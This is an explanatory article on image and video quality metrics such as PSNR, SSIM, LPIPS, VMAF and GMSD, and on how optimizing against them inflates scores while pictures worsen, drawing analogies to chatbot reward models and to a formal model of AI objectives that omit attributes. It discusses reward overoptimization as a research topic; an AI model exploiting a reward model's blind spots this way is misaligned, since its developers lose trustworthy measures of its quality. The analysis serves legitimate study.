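# What optimizing against image and video quality metrics shows about the blind spots of learned judges

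## Quality metrics, and what changes when a system is optimized to score well on them

An image or video quality metric is a program that gives a picture a score meant to predict how good the picture looks to people. Li (2020), in *On VMAF’s property in the presence of image enhancement operations*, took one uncompressed frame from a test clip, ran a common sharpening filter over it, and scored both versions with VMAF, Netflix's video quality metric. The untouched original got 97.4 and the sharpened copy got 112.0. (VMAF normally stops at 100; Li switched the cap off so that the difference would show.)

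Engineers use quality metrics because asking people to judge pictures is slow and expensive. They have tuned codecs (programs that compress and decompress video), networks that restore or enlarge photographs, and more recently image generators to score well on one metric or another. Often the score rose while viewers saw artifacts, which are visible faults introduced by the processing, such as blur, ringing, halos, banding, wrong colors or malformed objects. AI developers now face a similar problem when they train chatbots and image generators to raise the score of a reward model, a neural network fitted to human choices. Image metrics provide a long record of what happens when a system is optimized hard against an imperfect scorer.

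### Metrics with and without an original

A full-reference metric compares a picture with its original. Codec engineers can use one because they always have the source video. A no-reference metric takes only the picture itself, so it is the only option for a phone photo or a generated image, which has no original. *Image Quality Assessment* (Wang, Bovik and colleagues, 2004) also describes an intermediate type, which is given a few features of the original.

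Most full-reference metrics are designed to treat the original as perfect, so a copy can at best equal it, but some are not. Ding, Ma and colleagues (2020) point out in *Comparison of Full-Reference Image Quality Models for Optimization of Image Processing Systems* that one older metric, visual information fidelity (VIF), can rate a processed picture above its source. VIF is a component of VMAF.

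### What the common metrics compute

The simplest full-reference metric is the mean squared error between pixels:

$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i - y_i)^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of pixels, $x_i$ is the value of pixel $i$ in the original and $y_i$ its value in the copy. PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, puts the same quantity on a logarithmic scale, in decibels, where higher is better:

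$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{L^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

$L$ is the largest value a pixel can take, 255 in an ordinary 8-bit image.

Suppose an original image has four pixels with the values 100, 120, 140 and 160. A copy that is 10 levels brighter throughout has an MSE of 100 and a PSNR of $10\log_{10}(65025/100)$, or about 28.1 dB. A second copy has three pixels exactly right and the last one off by 20. Its squared errors add up to 400, so it has the same MSE and PSNR as the first. Over a whole photograph, the first kind of error would brighten the image slightly, while the second would cover it in specks.

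Wang and colleagues made the same point with a photograph of boats. They distorted it in five ways, adjusting each to give an MSE of about 210, or a PSNR of 24.9 dB. The version with shifted brightness looks nearly untouched, while the blurred and heavily compressed versions look bad.

Their alternative was SSIM, structural similarity. It compares the two pictures inside a small window that slides across the image, and then averages the results over all positions:

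$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,y) = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + C_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2)}$$

In each window, $\mu_x$ and $\mu_y$ are the average pixel values of the original and the copy, and $\sigma_x^2$ and $\sigma_y^2$ are their variances, which measure local contrast. The covariance $\sigma_{xy}$ is high when the pixel values of the two images rise and fall together. $C_1 = (0.01L)^2$ and $C_2 = (0.03L)^2$ are small constants that keep the fraction stable in dark or flat regions. Identical windows score 1.

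The formula explains why the brightness-shifted boats score well. Adding the same amount to every pixel changes neither the variances nor the covariance, so the contrast and pattern parts stay at exactly 1. Only the brightness part falls, and only slightly. An MSE of 210 corresponds to a uniform shift of about 14.5 levels, which lowers that part to 0.994 in a window with an average of 120. Wang and colleagues measured whole-picture scores of 0.990 for the brightness shift, 0.917 for stretched contrast, 0.775 for scattered black and white specks, 0.705 for blur and 0.695 for JPEG compression. A common variant, MS-SSIM, compares contrast and pattern at several image scales and brightness only at the coarsest one.

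Nobody fitted PSNR or SSIM to human ratings. (Wang and colleagues call their settings for the two constants "somewhat arbitrary".) LPIPS, by contrast, is a learned judge, meaning a scorer fitted to human ratings or choices. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, started from neural networks that other researchers had trained to recognize objects in photographs. Each layer of such a network turns a picture into a grid of positions, with a list of numbers at each position that records which visual features are present there. LPIPS feeds both pictures through the network and measures how far these lists differ:

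$$d(x,y) = \sum_{l}\frac{1}{H_l W_l}\sum_{h,w}\left\lVert w_l \odot \left(\hat f^{\,l}_{hw}(x) - \hat f^{\,l}_{hw}(y)\right)\right\rVert_2^2$$

The index $l$ runs over the layers used, and $H_l$ and $W_l$ are the height and width of the grid at layer $l$. $\hat f^{\,l}_{hw}(x)$ is the feature vector for picture $x$ at position $(h,w)$, rescaled to unit length. The vector $w_l$ holds one weight for each feature, $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and the double bars with the exponent mean the sum of the squared entries. LPIPS is a distance, so lower is better.

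The weights $w_l$ are fitted to human judgments. Zhang and colleagues showed people a 64-by-64-pixel patch and two damaged versions of it and asked which version was closer to the original. People took about three seconds per answer, and the dataset, BAPPS, holds 484,000 judgments. Even with this much data, a function fitted directly to the judgments did not generalize. Taking features from object recognition and learning only how to weight them worked much better. These features beat SSIM even before weighting, while networks with random, untrained features did far worse.

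DISTS, a later metric on the same kind of features, was designed to allow for changes such as a codec replacing one patch of grass with another, where the pixels all change but a viewer probably sees no loss. It compares corresponding feature maps in the manner of SSIM, with one term for texture (roughly, how strongly a feature is present overall) and one for structure (whether it is present in the same places). As Ding and colleagues describe it, the metric is sensitive to distorted structure but tolerates resampled texture and modest geometric shifts. Its mapping from pictures to features is also injective, so two different pictures never have identical features.

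VMAF, the metric in the sharpening example, scores each frame using several hand-built measurements: VIF at four scales, a measure of lost detail, and a measure of motion. A regression fitted to viewers' ratings combines them into one number, and the video's score is the average over frames. Sharpening raises the score because VIF and the detail measure both increase when local contrast exceeds the original's. Netflix developed VMAF for compressed films and television shows, and it became a de facto standard in the video industry. Bampis, Li and colleagues announced a new generation of models in *VMAF v1* (June 2026), so experiments published before then used the older ones.

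### How researchers check a metric against people

The standard test uses a fixed collection of damaged pictures that people have already rated. Wang and colleagues compressed 29 photographs with JPEG and its successor JPEG2000 at many settings, which gave 344 pictures, and between 13 and 25 people rated each one on a scale from "bad" to "excellent". The average rating is the picture's opinion score, often abbreviated MOS for mean opinion score. The researchers then ask whether the metric puts the pictures in the same order as the opinion scores do. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation:

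$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of pictures and $d_i$ is the difference between picture $i$'s rank by the metric and its rank by the people. A perfect match gives 1. With five pictures, a metric that gets the order right except for exchanging the best two still reaches 0.9.

When the human data are pairwise choices, a metric scores higher if it agrees with more of the viewers. *Learning a distance measure from the information-estimation geometry of data* (2025) gives the scoring rule for BAPPS. If a share $p$ of the viewers found the first version closer to the reference, the metric earns $p$ for choosing the first, $1-p$ for choosing the second and one half for a tie. For example, if four of five viewers prefer the first version, the metric earns 0.8 for choosing it. No metric can average 1 unless the viewers are unanimous, so a middling score may reflect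 disagreement among viewers as much as faults in the metric.

A high correlation with opinion scores is evidence only about how a metric performs on the kinds of pictures in the collection. Li's memo shows this most clearly. Li built a version of VMAF that gives no credit for enhancement (Netflix calls it NEG, for "no enhancement gain") and tested it alongside ordinary VMAF on two collections of rated video that contained only compression and scaling damage. Both versions correlated equally well with opinion scores. But ordinary VMAF scores the sharpened frame 14.6 points above the original, while NEG scores it 12.1 points below. With histogram equalization, a filter that boosts contrast more aggressively, ordinary VMAF is 46.6 points above and NEG 18.7 below. Because the rated videos contained no enhancement, validation on them could not show which version to trust with a sharpened picture.

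Even a large collection of damaged pictures covers only a tiny fraction of what a program could produce. TID2013, one of the biggest traditional collections, has 3,000 pictures made from 25 originals and 24 types of distortion, while a single 64-by-64 color patch has over 12,000 independent values. The people who assemble these collections also choose the pictures with known kinds of damage in mind. Ding and colleagues give an example of a flaw that such collections can miss. GMSD, a fast metric that performs fairly well on the standard collections, compares edges point by point, and its score measures how much the comparison varies across the picture. If damage is severe but equally severe everywhere, the variation is zero, and GMSD returns its best possible score.

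A metric's agreement with human ratings on a test collection may also overstate how well it ranks an optimized system's outputs. Wang and colleagues chose compression settings that would spread opinion scores evenly from bad to excellent, which is sensible for a test, but telling bad pictures from excellent ones is comparatively easy. An optimized system produces pictures bunched near the top of the metric's scale, where differences are finer and the metric's own errors help decide which picture ranks first. In the five-picture example, swapping the best two pictures lowered the metric's correlation by only a tenth, but a system that outputs only the top-ranked picture would have output the wrong one. Ding and colleagues also warn that some of the published agreement may be overfitting, because researchers have developed new metrics against the same few collections for years.

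In a direct test, researchers changed the pixels of a JPEG-compressed photograph step by step to improve its score on each of 17 full-reference metrics, which compare an image with the original. Every score improved substantially, but many of the resulting pictures looked worse than the compressed photograph.

### Reporting a score, choosing by it, training on it

How much this matters depends on what the score is used for. If a team only runs the metric on a finished encoder and publishes the result, the score cannot affect the pictures, which already exist. In practice, developers also check the score after each change and keep the changes that raise it. Codec comparisons give them a reason to do this, and *Hacking VMAF and VMAF NEG* (2021) traces the NEG version of VMAF to the discovery that preprocessing a video can artificially raise its VMAF score.

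A metric has more influence when it is used to choose among finished outputs, as when a generator makes 16 pictures and a program keeps the one with the highest score. The metric's mistakes then affect what people see, but the harm is limited. A fault that appears in one of 10,000 ordinary outputs can appear in at most 16 of 10,000 selected ones, however highly it scores, because it has to be among the 16 candidates to be selected. This limit rises quickly when a system makes many small choices instead of one big one. A video encoder chooses among alternatives for every block of every frame, so with two candidates for each of 100 blocks, it is in effect selecting from $2^{100}$ possible frames.

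Training can move a system's outputs well beyond what it normally produced before. If the metric is differentiable, each training step calculates how each pixel of the output should change to raise the score, and adjusts the network's weights accordingly. Reinforcement learning needs only the scores, which it uses to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Both methods build on the previous round, so a kind of picture that the untrained system would have made once in a million attempts can become its normal output, if training can reach it through a series of rising scores. Chatbot developers commonly add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, which slows this process but doesn't change its direction.

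Optimizing for a quality metric can still improve pictures. Ding and colleagues cite several early projects in photo restoration, video coding and image synthesis that got better-looking pictures by optimizing SSIM instead of MSE. But a score can keep rising after the pictures have stopped improving. Overoptimization is pushing the score past the point where higher scores stop meaning better results for people, and that point can't be identified from the score alone.

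### Reward models

A reward model is a learned judge whose score developers use to train another model. For a chatbot it is usually a language model modified to output a single number. People see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one, and the reward model learns to assign scores that predict their choices. The standard assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that the probability of preferring answer $A$ to answer $B$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

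$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

where $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the two scores. Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of 2 means that about 88% of choices should go to $A$. Training adjusts the network until the choices people actually made are as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing a loss known as cross-entropy. Only differences matter, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary.

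LPIPS was trained in nearly the same way as a reward model. Its training examples are also pairs with a human choice attached, with the original patch in place of the prompt. Zhang and colleagues used a small extra network to turn the pair's two distances from the original into a predicted share of human votes, and fitted the weights with the same cross-entropy loss. *Evaluating Perceptual Distance Models by Fitting Binomial Distributions to Two-Alternative Forced Choice* (2024) argues that a fair comparison would need a separate extra network for every distance under test, and instead models the vote counts directly as binomial data. LPIPS and reward models also both get most of their knowledge from a network trained for another task, because there are too few human choices to train one from scratch. VMAF is less similar because its regression was trained on opinion scores and its inputs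 are a few hand-designed measurements.

Reward models differ from image metrics in ways that limit the comparison. A full-reference metric compares an image with an original, but a prompt has many good answers, so a reward model is closer to a no-reference metric. The human judgments are also harder to make for reward models. People can decide at a glance which of two small patches is closer to a third, but choosing the better of two long answers involves truth, tone and usefulness, and a reader may miss an error in either. Both differences suggest that image metrics are the easier case, so their failures under optimization are a reason to worry about reward models. But a reward model is far larger than any of these metrics, and its developers can collect new human choices on the trained system's latest outputs, while users of a published metric generally have to use it unchanged, sometimes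 for years.

### Blind spots and wrongly rewarded changes

A blind spot is a difference that people notice but that barely changes a judge's score. The older VMAF models measure only the brightness of each frame, so an encoder could turn every face slightly green without lowering the score, as long as it kept the brightness constant.

A wrongly rewarded change is one that raises the score even though people do not value it or actively dislike it. Heavy sharpening under VMAF is an example. Li accepts that properly applied sharpening can make a video look better to viewers, but objects that VMAF overestimates quality even when the sharpening is overdone. The memo reports no viewer ratings for the frame that scored 112.0, so some of the extra points may be deserved. Only viewer ratings could show at what strength the filter stops helping.

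Optimization affects color errors and oversharpening differently. VMAF's score neither rewards nor penalizes green faces, so they appear only by accident or if something else favors them, such as the bits an encoder saves by storing color coarsely. Oversharpening needs no other cause, because each step toward it raises the score. The repairs differ as well. Giving no credit for contrast beyond the original's removes the incentive to oversharpen, but catching color errors requires a new measurement. Netflix made both changes in 2026. According to thenote.app's *VMAF v1*, a summary of the company's announcement, the new models measure color faults and banding and use the no-enhancement-gain mode by default. Bampis and colleagues also added a measure of visible impairments such as blockiness, to which the older detail measure may have been less sensitive.

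## What mathematics says about a property the judge ignores

The older VMAF models could not register a green face because color was not part of their input. A judge can also lose a property later, when it computes features or combines local scores into one number. And a learned judge may not have learned about a property that never varied in the pictures people rated. Simple mathematics shows how each kind of loss affects a system optimized against the judge, and why some damage would remain even if the judge measured every pixel.

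### Where a property drops out

Quality metrics often leave out part of the input. When Xue, Mou and colleagues (2013) introduced GMSD, the fast edge-based metric, they compared it with 11 others and ran them all on the brightness channel alone, as most earlier researchers had. On many test collections, ignoring color makes almost no difference to the results. LIVE, a standard one, contains compression, noise, blur and transmission errors, but no damage aimed at color. In figures that Ding and colleagues compiled, VSI, a metric that can use color, has a rank correlation with LIVE's opinion scores of 0.953 on grayscale pictures and 0.952 on color ones, so a team that tested only on LIVE would have had no reason to add color. On TID2013, which includes changes in color saturation, adding color raises the correlation from 0.805 to 0.897.

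Features can discard a property of the input. GMSD measures the strength of an edge from differences between nearby pixels. If no pixel hits the maximum value, adding 30 levels to every pixel changes none of these differences, so the brighter copy gets a perfect score.

Local scores can also cancel when a metric pools them, meaning that it combines them into a single number. GMSD first computes a similarity at each pixel $i$:

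$$\mathrm{GMS}(i)=\frac{2\,m_r(i)\,m_d(i)+c}{m_r(i)^2+m_d(i)^2+c}$$

Here $m_r(i)$ and $m_d(i)$ are the edge strengths in the reference and the damaged copy, and $c$ is a small constant. Equal edge strengths give 1. Most metrics would now take the average, but GMSD takes the standard deviation:

$$\mathrm{GMSD}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\left(\mathrm{GMS}(i)-\overline{\mathrm{GMS}}\right)^2}$$

The bar marks the average over all $N$ pixels, and lower scores are better. Xue and colleagues used the standard deviation because ordinary damage is uneven. Blur ruins grass but barely changes a clear sky, so a wide spread of local similarities usually indicates a bad picture. They compare a noisy photograph of people fishing with a blurred photograph of a flower. Viewers found the flower much worse, but the average similarities were nearly equal, at 0.885 and 0.875. The standard deviations were 0.142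 and 0.195, which correctly ranks the flower as worse.

The spread disappears when damage is even. If four pixels have similarities of 1, 1, 1 and 0.6, the standard deviation is 0.17, but if all four fall to 0.5, it is zero. A system optimized for GMSD can therefore improve its score by damaging the good parts of a picture until they match the bad parts, so GMSD wrongly rewards some damage as well as being blind to even damage.

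The published results contain a hint of the problem. A change of contrast affects the whole picture, and on the contrast changes in TID2008, a predecessor of TID2013, GMSD's rank correlation with opinion scores was only 0.466, compared with 0.663 for plain averaging of the same similarities. On TID2008 as a whole, however, GMSD had the higher correlation, 0.891 to 0.848, and it had the best overall average of all the metrics Xue and colleagues tested. *Mean Deviation Similarity Index* (Ziaei Nafchi, Shahkolaei and colleagues, 2016) later added a measure of color similarity, which the design had lacked, but kept pooling by deviation, so the cancellation remained.

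The last kind of loss happens before a learned judge exists. Suppose people's opinion of a picture is $3b+2c$, where $b$ is sharpness and $c$ is color accuracy, and every picture in the training set has $c=1$. The formulas $3b+2$, $3b+2c$ and $3b-10c+12$ all fit the ratings perfectly. On a new picture with $c=0.5$, they give $3b+2$, $3b+1$ and $3b+7$, so the color fault has no effect on the first score and raises the last one. If the developers add the usual penalty for large weights, they will probably get the first formula, which leaves out color. In a large neural network, the outcome is harder to predict because it depends on the starting weights and whatever else the network has learned.

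Rated image collections can also lack combinations of damage. Xue and colleagues noted that the main collections of the time covered a few classical kinds of damage and applied only one to each picture, so the ratings did not show how people react to, say, blur and noise together.

### Several pictures with the best score

Every metric gives many pictures the same score, because it reduces millions of pixel values to one number. For optimization, ties for the best score matter most. If only the original can get that score, a search that reaches it has recovered the original. But if the metric's features are many-to-one, meaning that different pictures can have identical features, other pictures tie with the original.

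Suppose a feature is the average of two neighboring pixels. An original with the values 100 and 140 has the feature 120. A copy with 120 and 120, where the edge has vanished, has the same feature, and so does a copy with 0 and 240, where the edge is six times as strong. Networks built for object recognition repeatedly average or subsample in this way. They also set negative values to zero, so −3 and −50 become the same. GTI-CNN, a metric that Ding and colleagues describe, has four such stages. Its designers wanted it to tolerate small shifts and rotations, and it does, but it loses a great deal of information in the process.

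Nothing in the score favors the original over the pictures that tie with it, so the result of a search depends on where the search starts. Ding and colleagues found that metrics with many-to-one features recovered more of a photograph's structure from a JPEG-compressed copy than from random noise, since the compressed copy already had roughly the right local brightness. (When they trained networks on various metrics, some produced ringing or white dots.)

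*The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (Blau and Michaeli, 2017) extends this to whole restoration methods. It proves that if more than one method achieves the lowest possible average distance from the originals, at least one of them produces pictures with the wrong statistics. A tie means that some damaged inputs have several equally good answers. One method could always choose from one part of that set, and another could always choose from the rest. The two would produce different mixtures of pictures, and at most one mixture can match the real one.

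One-to-one features guarantee only that there are no exact ties for the top score. Mean squared error on raw pixels is one-to-one, but it still has a serious fault, which is blur. A color difference may also survive in the features but count for so little in the final score that it is nearly left out.

### Moving errors to where nobody measures them

How little is too little? Suppose a codec has to store two independent quantities, brightness and color, each with a variance of 1, and has 4 bits for both. For Gaussian data, the least average squared error achievable with $R$ bits is

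$$D = 2^{-2R}$$

so each extra bit cuts the error to a quarter. With no bits the decoder can only guess the average, and the error is 1. Suppose also that viewers care equally about both quantities. The best split is then 2 bits each, for errors of 0.0625 and 0.0625.

When the codec is tuned with a metric that measures only brightness, it assigns all 4 bits to brightness. The measured error falls from 0.0625 to 0.0039, a sixteenfold improvement, or 12 dB in PSNR. The color error rises to 1, and the total error that viewers experience is about eight times what it was.

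Giving color a small weight $w$ in the metric helps less than one might expect. The codec now minimizes $D_b + wD_c$, where $D_b$ and $D_c$ are the errors in brightness and color. At the best split, moving a sliver of a bit from one to the other gains nothing, and since each error shrinks in proportion to itself, this happens when $D_b = wD_c$. The bit budget fixes the product of the errors at $D_bD_c = 2^{-8}$. Together these give

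$$D_c = \frac{0.0625}{\sqrt{w}}$$

| Weight on color | Bits for brightness | Bits for color | Brightness error | Color error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| 0.1 | 2.83 | 1.17 | 0.020 | 0.198 |
| 0.01 | 3.66 | 0.34 | 0.0063 | 0.625 |
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 0.0039 | 1 |

With a weight of 0.01, color still loses most of its quality. Because of the square root, halving the color error takes four times the weight. For any weight below 1/256, the formula gives an error above 1, so color gets no bits. A metric with a weight of 0.003 on color responds to color in a laboratory test, but a codec tuned on it behaves exactly as if the metric ignored color.

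Viewers are less sensitive to fine detail in color than in brightness, so codecs are right to use fewer bits for color detail. The metric in the example gives color detail even less weight than viewers do. Optimizing against it moves error into color detail, where the metric undercounts it, so part of the measured improvement comes from moving error rather than reducing it.

### Why squared error produces blur

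Blur has a different cause, since squared error covers every pixel and channel equally. It comes from uncertainty about the original. Suppose a restoration network has to fill in a row of four pixels that contains one sharp edge, from 0 to 200, but its input doesn't show where the edge is. The original is equally likely to be 0, 200, 200, 200 or 0, 0, 0, 200.

If the network outputs either possible original, it is exactly right half the time. The other half of the time, two pixels are off by 200, for a total squared error of 80,000, so the expected error is 40,000. If it outputs the average, 0, 100, 100, 200, two pixels are always off by 100, and the error is always 20,000. The average has half the expected error, although it contains a gradual slope that neither original has.

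This holds generally. For any guess $g$ about an unknown value $x$,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(x-g)^2\right] = \mathrm{Var}(x) + \left(\mathbb{E}[x]-g\right)^2$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over the possibilities. The first term doesn't depend on the guess, so the best guess makes the second term zero by answering with the mean. In a real photograph the possibilities are all the sharp pictures that could have produced the damaged one, weighted by how likely they are. Averaging them blurs whatever they disagree about, such as the exact position of every hair.

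Another method is to choose the single most probable original, which is always a possible picture. Blau and Michaeli tested both methods on heavily noised grids of handwritten digits and some blank squares. Minimizing squared error gave blurred digits. Choosing the most probable picture gave sharp results, but more digits disappeared as the noise increased. Before the noisy image was considered, a square had a 1/11 chance of being blank but only a 1/59,400 chance of being any particular digit image. When the noise hid most of the evidence, blank became the most probable answer, even though ten in eleven squares contained a digit.

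### Accuracy against realism

In both cases the outputs as a group had the wrong statistics, with too much gray or too many blanks. Blau and Michaeli proved that for every measure of the distance between a picture and its original, there is some conflict between minimizing that distance and getting the group's statistics right.

In their setup, nature draws an original $X$ from the distribution of natural pictures, $p_X$. Some process damages it to give $Y$, and a restoration method turns $Y$ into an output $\hat X$, possibly with some randomness. The method has no access to $X$ except through $Y$, and the damage can't be fully reversed. Distortion is the average distance between original and output, $\mathbb{E}[\Delta(X,\hat X)]$, where $\Delta$ can be squared error, an inverted SSIM, a distance between neural features or anything else that is zero for a perfect copy and never negative.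 Lack of realism is a divergence $d(p_X,p_{\hat X})$, a number that measures how far the distribution of outputs is from the distribution of natural pictures. The best realism available at a given level of distortion $D$ is then

$$P(D)=\min_{p_{\hat X|Y}} d(p_X,p_{\hat X})\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[\Delta(X,\hat X)]\le D$$

By the theorem, $P(D)$ never rises as $D$ grows, and it is convex if $d$ is convex in its second argument, as most common divergences are.

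The first part holds because a looser limit on distortion allows every method that the tighter limit allowed, so the minimum can't get worse. To prove convexity, we can take the best methods at two levels of distortion and build a third that chooses between them by a coin flip for each picture. Its average distortion lies between theirs. Its outputs are a mixture of theirs, and because $d$ is convex, the mixture is no further from natural pictures than the average of the two distances. The best method at the intermediate distortion must do at least as well as this third method.

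If $P(D)$ only had to never rise, it could be zero everywhere, and accuracy and realism would not conflict. Another of their theorems rules this out in most cases of interest. If exactly one method achieves the least distortion, its output may match the natural distribution for a particular combination of pictures and damage, but some arbitrarily small change to that combination will break the match. Once the curve starts above zero, convexity makes it fall until it reaches zero, fastest at the start, so the last small gains in accuracy reduce realism the most.

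Let a single number $X$ stand in for the picture, drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and let $Y$ be $X$ plus independent noise of variance 1. The estimate of $X$ from $Y$ with the least mean squared error is $Y/2$, and its error is 0.5. Since $Y$ has variance 2, $Y/2$ has variance 0.5, which is half the variance of $X$. The estimates therefore cluster too closely around zero, which corresponds to blur in a picture.

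The output must have a variance of 1 to match the true distribution, and $Y/\sqrt2$ does. An answer of the form $aY$ has an error of $1-2a+2a^2$, which is 0.586 when $a=1/\sqrt2$. Many restoration systems instead achieve realism by posterior sampling, which means drawing an answer at random from the distribution of the original given $Y$. Given $Y$, the original and the sample vary independently around $Y/2$, each with variance 0.5, so the error is 1.0. Ignoring $Y$ and drawing a value at random from the true distribution would also match that distribution perfectly, but with an error of 2.

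Blau and Michaeli proved that for squared error, perfect realism never requires more than twice the least error, or 3 dB of PSNR, because posterior sampling always achieves exactly that. In the example the necessary price is only 0.7 dB. Freirich, Michaeli and Meir (2021), in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*, found the whole curve for squared error when the measure of realism is the Wasserstein-2 distance, which is based on how far one would have to move the outputs to make their distribution match the natural one:

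$$D(P)=D^*+(P^*-P)^2\quad\text{for } P\le P^*$$

$D^*$ is the least possible error, and $P^*$ is how far the least-error outputs are from natural ones. In the example, $P^*$ is the difference between two standard deviations, $1-0.707=0.293$, so the error at perfect realism is $0.5+0.293^2=0.586$, as before. Going halfway to perfect realism adds a quarter of the extra error, for a total of 0.521.

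Freirich and colleagues also showed that a weighted average of the least-error output and the best fully realistic one can reach any point on the curve. Posterior sampling achieves full realism with the least possible error only in special cases, for instance when the damaged picture determines some components exactly and reveals nothing about the rest. Zilberstein, Mardani and Segarra (2026), in *Flow Map Denoisers*, trained a single network with a setting that moves its output along the tradeoff. They proved that the output follows the optimal curve exactly for Gaussian data with equal variance in every direction. On photographs of faces and animals, where the proof does not apply, the output moved smoothly between the two ends.

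These theorems are less closely tied to human viewers than the word "perception" suggests. When the divergence $d$ is total variation, a common choice, it determines how often an ideal observer could tell outputs from real pictures. Human observers aren't ideal, so a method can fool them without matching the distribution of real pictures exactly. Blau and Michaeli say researchers don't yet know which divergence best fits human perception.

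They also compared 16 programs for enlarging photographs, using a no-reference metric for realism and six full-reference metrics for distortion. Organizers of a 2018 contest adopted this kind of comparison. On all six distortion metrics, no program combined the lowest distortion with the best realism. Accuracy and realism improved together among weak programs but moved in opposite directions among the best ones. This is another reason a metric's correlation with opinion scores on ordinary damaged pictures may not carry over to highly optimized ones. The conflict was milder for distortion metrics that capture more of a picture's content, so better metrics do help.

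But no full-reference metric can remove the conflict on its own, because realism in this sense is a property of a whole set of outputs, and the metric compares one output with one original. A no-reference judge that scores pictures one at a time has the same limitation. If a generator made the same excellent picture over and over, every copy would get a high score.

Later work connects realism to uncertainty. *Looks Too Good To Be True* (Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues, 2024) defines the inherent uncertainty of a restoration problem as the entropy power of the original given the damaged picture. For a single Gaussian number, entropy power is just the variance, so the example above has an inherent uncertainty of 0.5. The paper proves that if a method has perfect perceptual quality, the uncertainty of its error is at least twice the inherent uncertainty, and that this implies a tradeoff with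 squared error. In its analysis, the tradeoff gets steeper as the number of dimensions grows, and images have many dimensions.

Cohen and colleagues use a stricter standard of perceptual quality than Blau and Michaeli. For each damaged picture, the outputs must have the same distribution as the possible originals of that picture. Posterior sampling meets this standard, and the uncertainty of its error is 1.0. The answer $Y/\sqrt2$ matches the overall distribution but gives a single fixed output for each $Y$, so it fails the stricter standard, and its uncertainty stays at 0.5. Reproducing the full range of possible originals therefore doubles the uncertainty here, but realism in the looser sense doesn't always require that increase.

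### Objectives that leave out an attribute

The bit-allocation example has a general counterpart in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), which models a person who cares about $L$ attributes of the world and an AI system whose objective includes only $J$ of them, with $J<L$. The person's utility $U$ is continuous and rises with every attribute. A constraint $C(s)\le 0$ limits which states $s$ are possible, and $C$ also rises with every attribute, so increasing any attribute uses up some of a shared budget. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. The system changes the world step by step and eventually raises its objective as high as the constraint allows.

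If this process settles, every attribute that the objective omits ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the system could lower an omitted attribute slightly, use the freed budget to raise one that the objective includes, and get a higher score, so the process would not have settled. The color channel that received no bits is an example.

Reaching the minimum may be harmless if the minimum isn't bad. The main theorem gives the condition under which it is disastrous. Roughly, any sufficiently large change to the world must be either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, the set of possible states with utility of at least $u$ has to be compact for every $u$.) Under some further technical assumptions, this condition is met if returns diminish, so that the utility gained per unit of budget shrinks toward zero as an attribute grows. When the condition holds, optimization eventually pushes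 the person below any given level of utility, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. When it fails, there is some incomplete objective for which this guarantee doesn't hold.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Utility is highest, at 20, when each is 5. If the objective contains only revenue and engagement, the system ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. In their simulation, utility at first rose along with the objective, then leveled off and fell, so someone who checked only the early results would have concluded that the objective worked.

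They propose two remedies. One is to forbid the system from changing attributes the objective leaves out. Every gain in the objective is then a real gain, as long as the objective scores the attributes it includes the way the person values them. But the designers have to protect attributes they couldn't list in the first place.

The other remedy is to revise the objective as the system runs. In the worst case this doesn't help, because the system could do enormous harm to an omitted attribute for a tiny gain before anyone reacts, so the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the system is efficient, meaning that it sacrifices an omitted attribute only to the extent that this helps its objective, and that it changes the world slowly relative to how often the objective is revised. Under these assumptions, each small step is an improvement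 if the objective always contains the attributes that currently bring the most utility per unit of budget.

In the codec example, when brightness has all 4 bits, a little more budget for color reduces error 256 times as fast as the same amount for brightness. A designer who noticed this would switch the objective to color and keep adjusting until the rates were equal, at 2 bits each. In the general model, revising the objective reliably reaches the best state only when combined with the first remedy, and only if utility and the constraint have suitable curvature.

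For learned judges, the theorem covers blind spots but not changes the judge wrongly rewards, because it assumes that more of anything in the objective is good for the person. It also assumes that the objective omits an attribute entirely. A reward model probably gives at least some weight to most things people care about, so the middle rows of the bit-allocation table are a closer guide than the last row. Optimization still causes damage in the middle rows, but less than in the last.

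### When an ignored property survives

These arguments depend mostly on the budget. As with the green faces, an ignored property suffers only by accident or when harming it brings some gain. Suppose engineers tune a sharpening filter on a brightness-only metric, and the filter copies the color channels unchanged. Wrong colors would not lower the score, but the colors stay right because changing them would gain nothing. Even in the bit-allocation example, the color error stops at 1. A decoder that invented wild colors could make the error far larger without lowering its score, but it would score no better than a decoder that fills in the average color.

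A property the judge ignores can also improve during optimization. If a codec gets better at predicting how objects move between frames, it needs fewer bits for both brightness and color. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model allows for this as long as some of the budget is unused, and their theorems cover only where optimization ends, not how long it takes to get there. A team that stops early may therefore get the gains without the losses.

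In a codec, engineers can often see which properties compete, because they all draw on the same bits. In a neural network, sharpness and color may or may not compete for the same internal features, and training for one can disturb the other even when doing so brings no benefit. Researchers can't tell from theory which of these will happen in a given network, so they have to optimize real systems against real metrics and look at the pictures.

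## Single images altered to raise a metric's score

The simplest experiments of this kind require no training. A program calculates how to change each pixel of a single picture to move a metric's score, changes the pixels slightly and repeats. Sometimes the picture gets visibly worse while its score stays about the same or improves. In other cases the score changes a lot while the picture looks the same to people.

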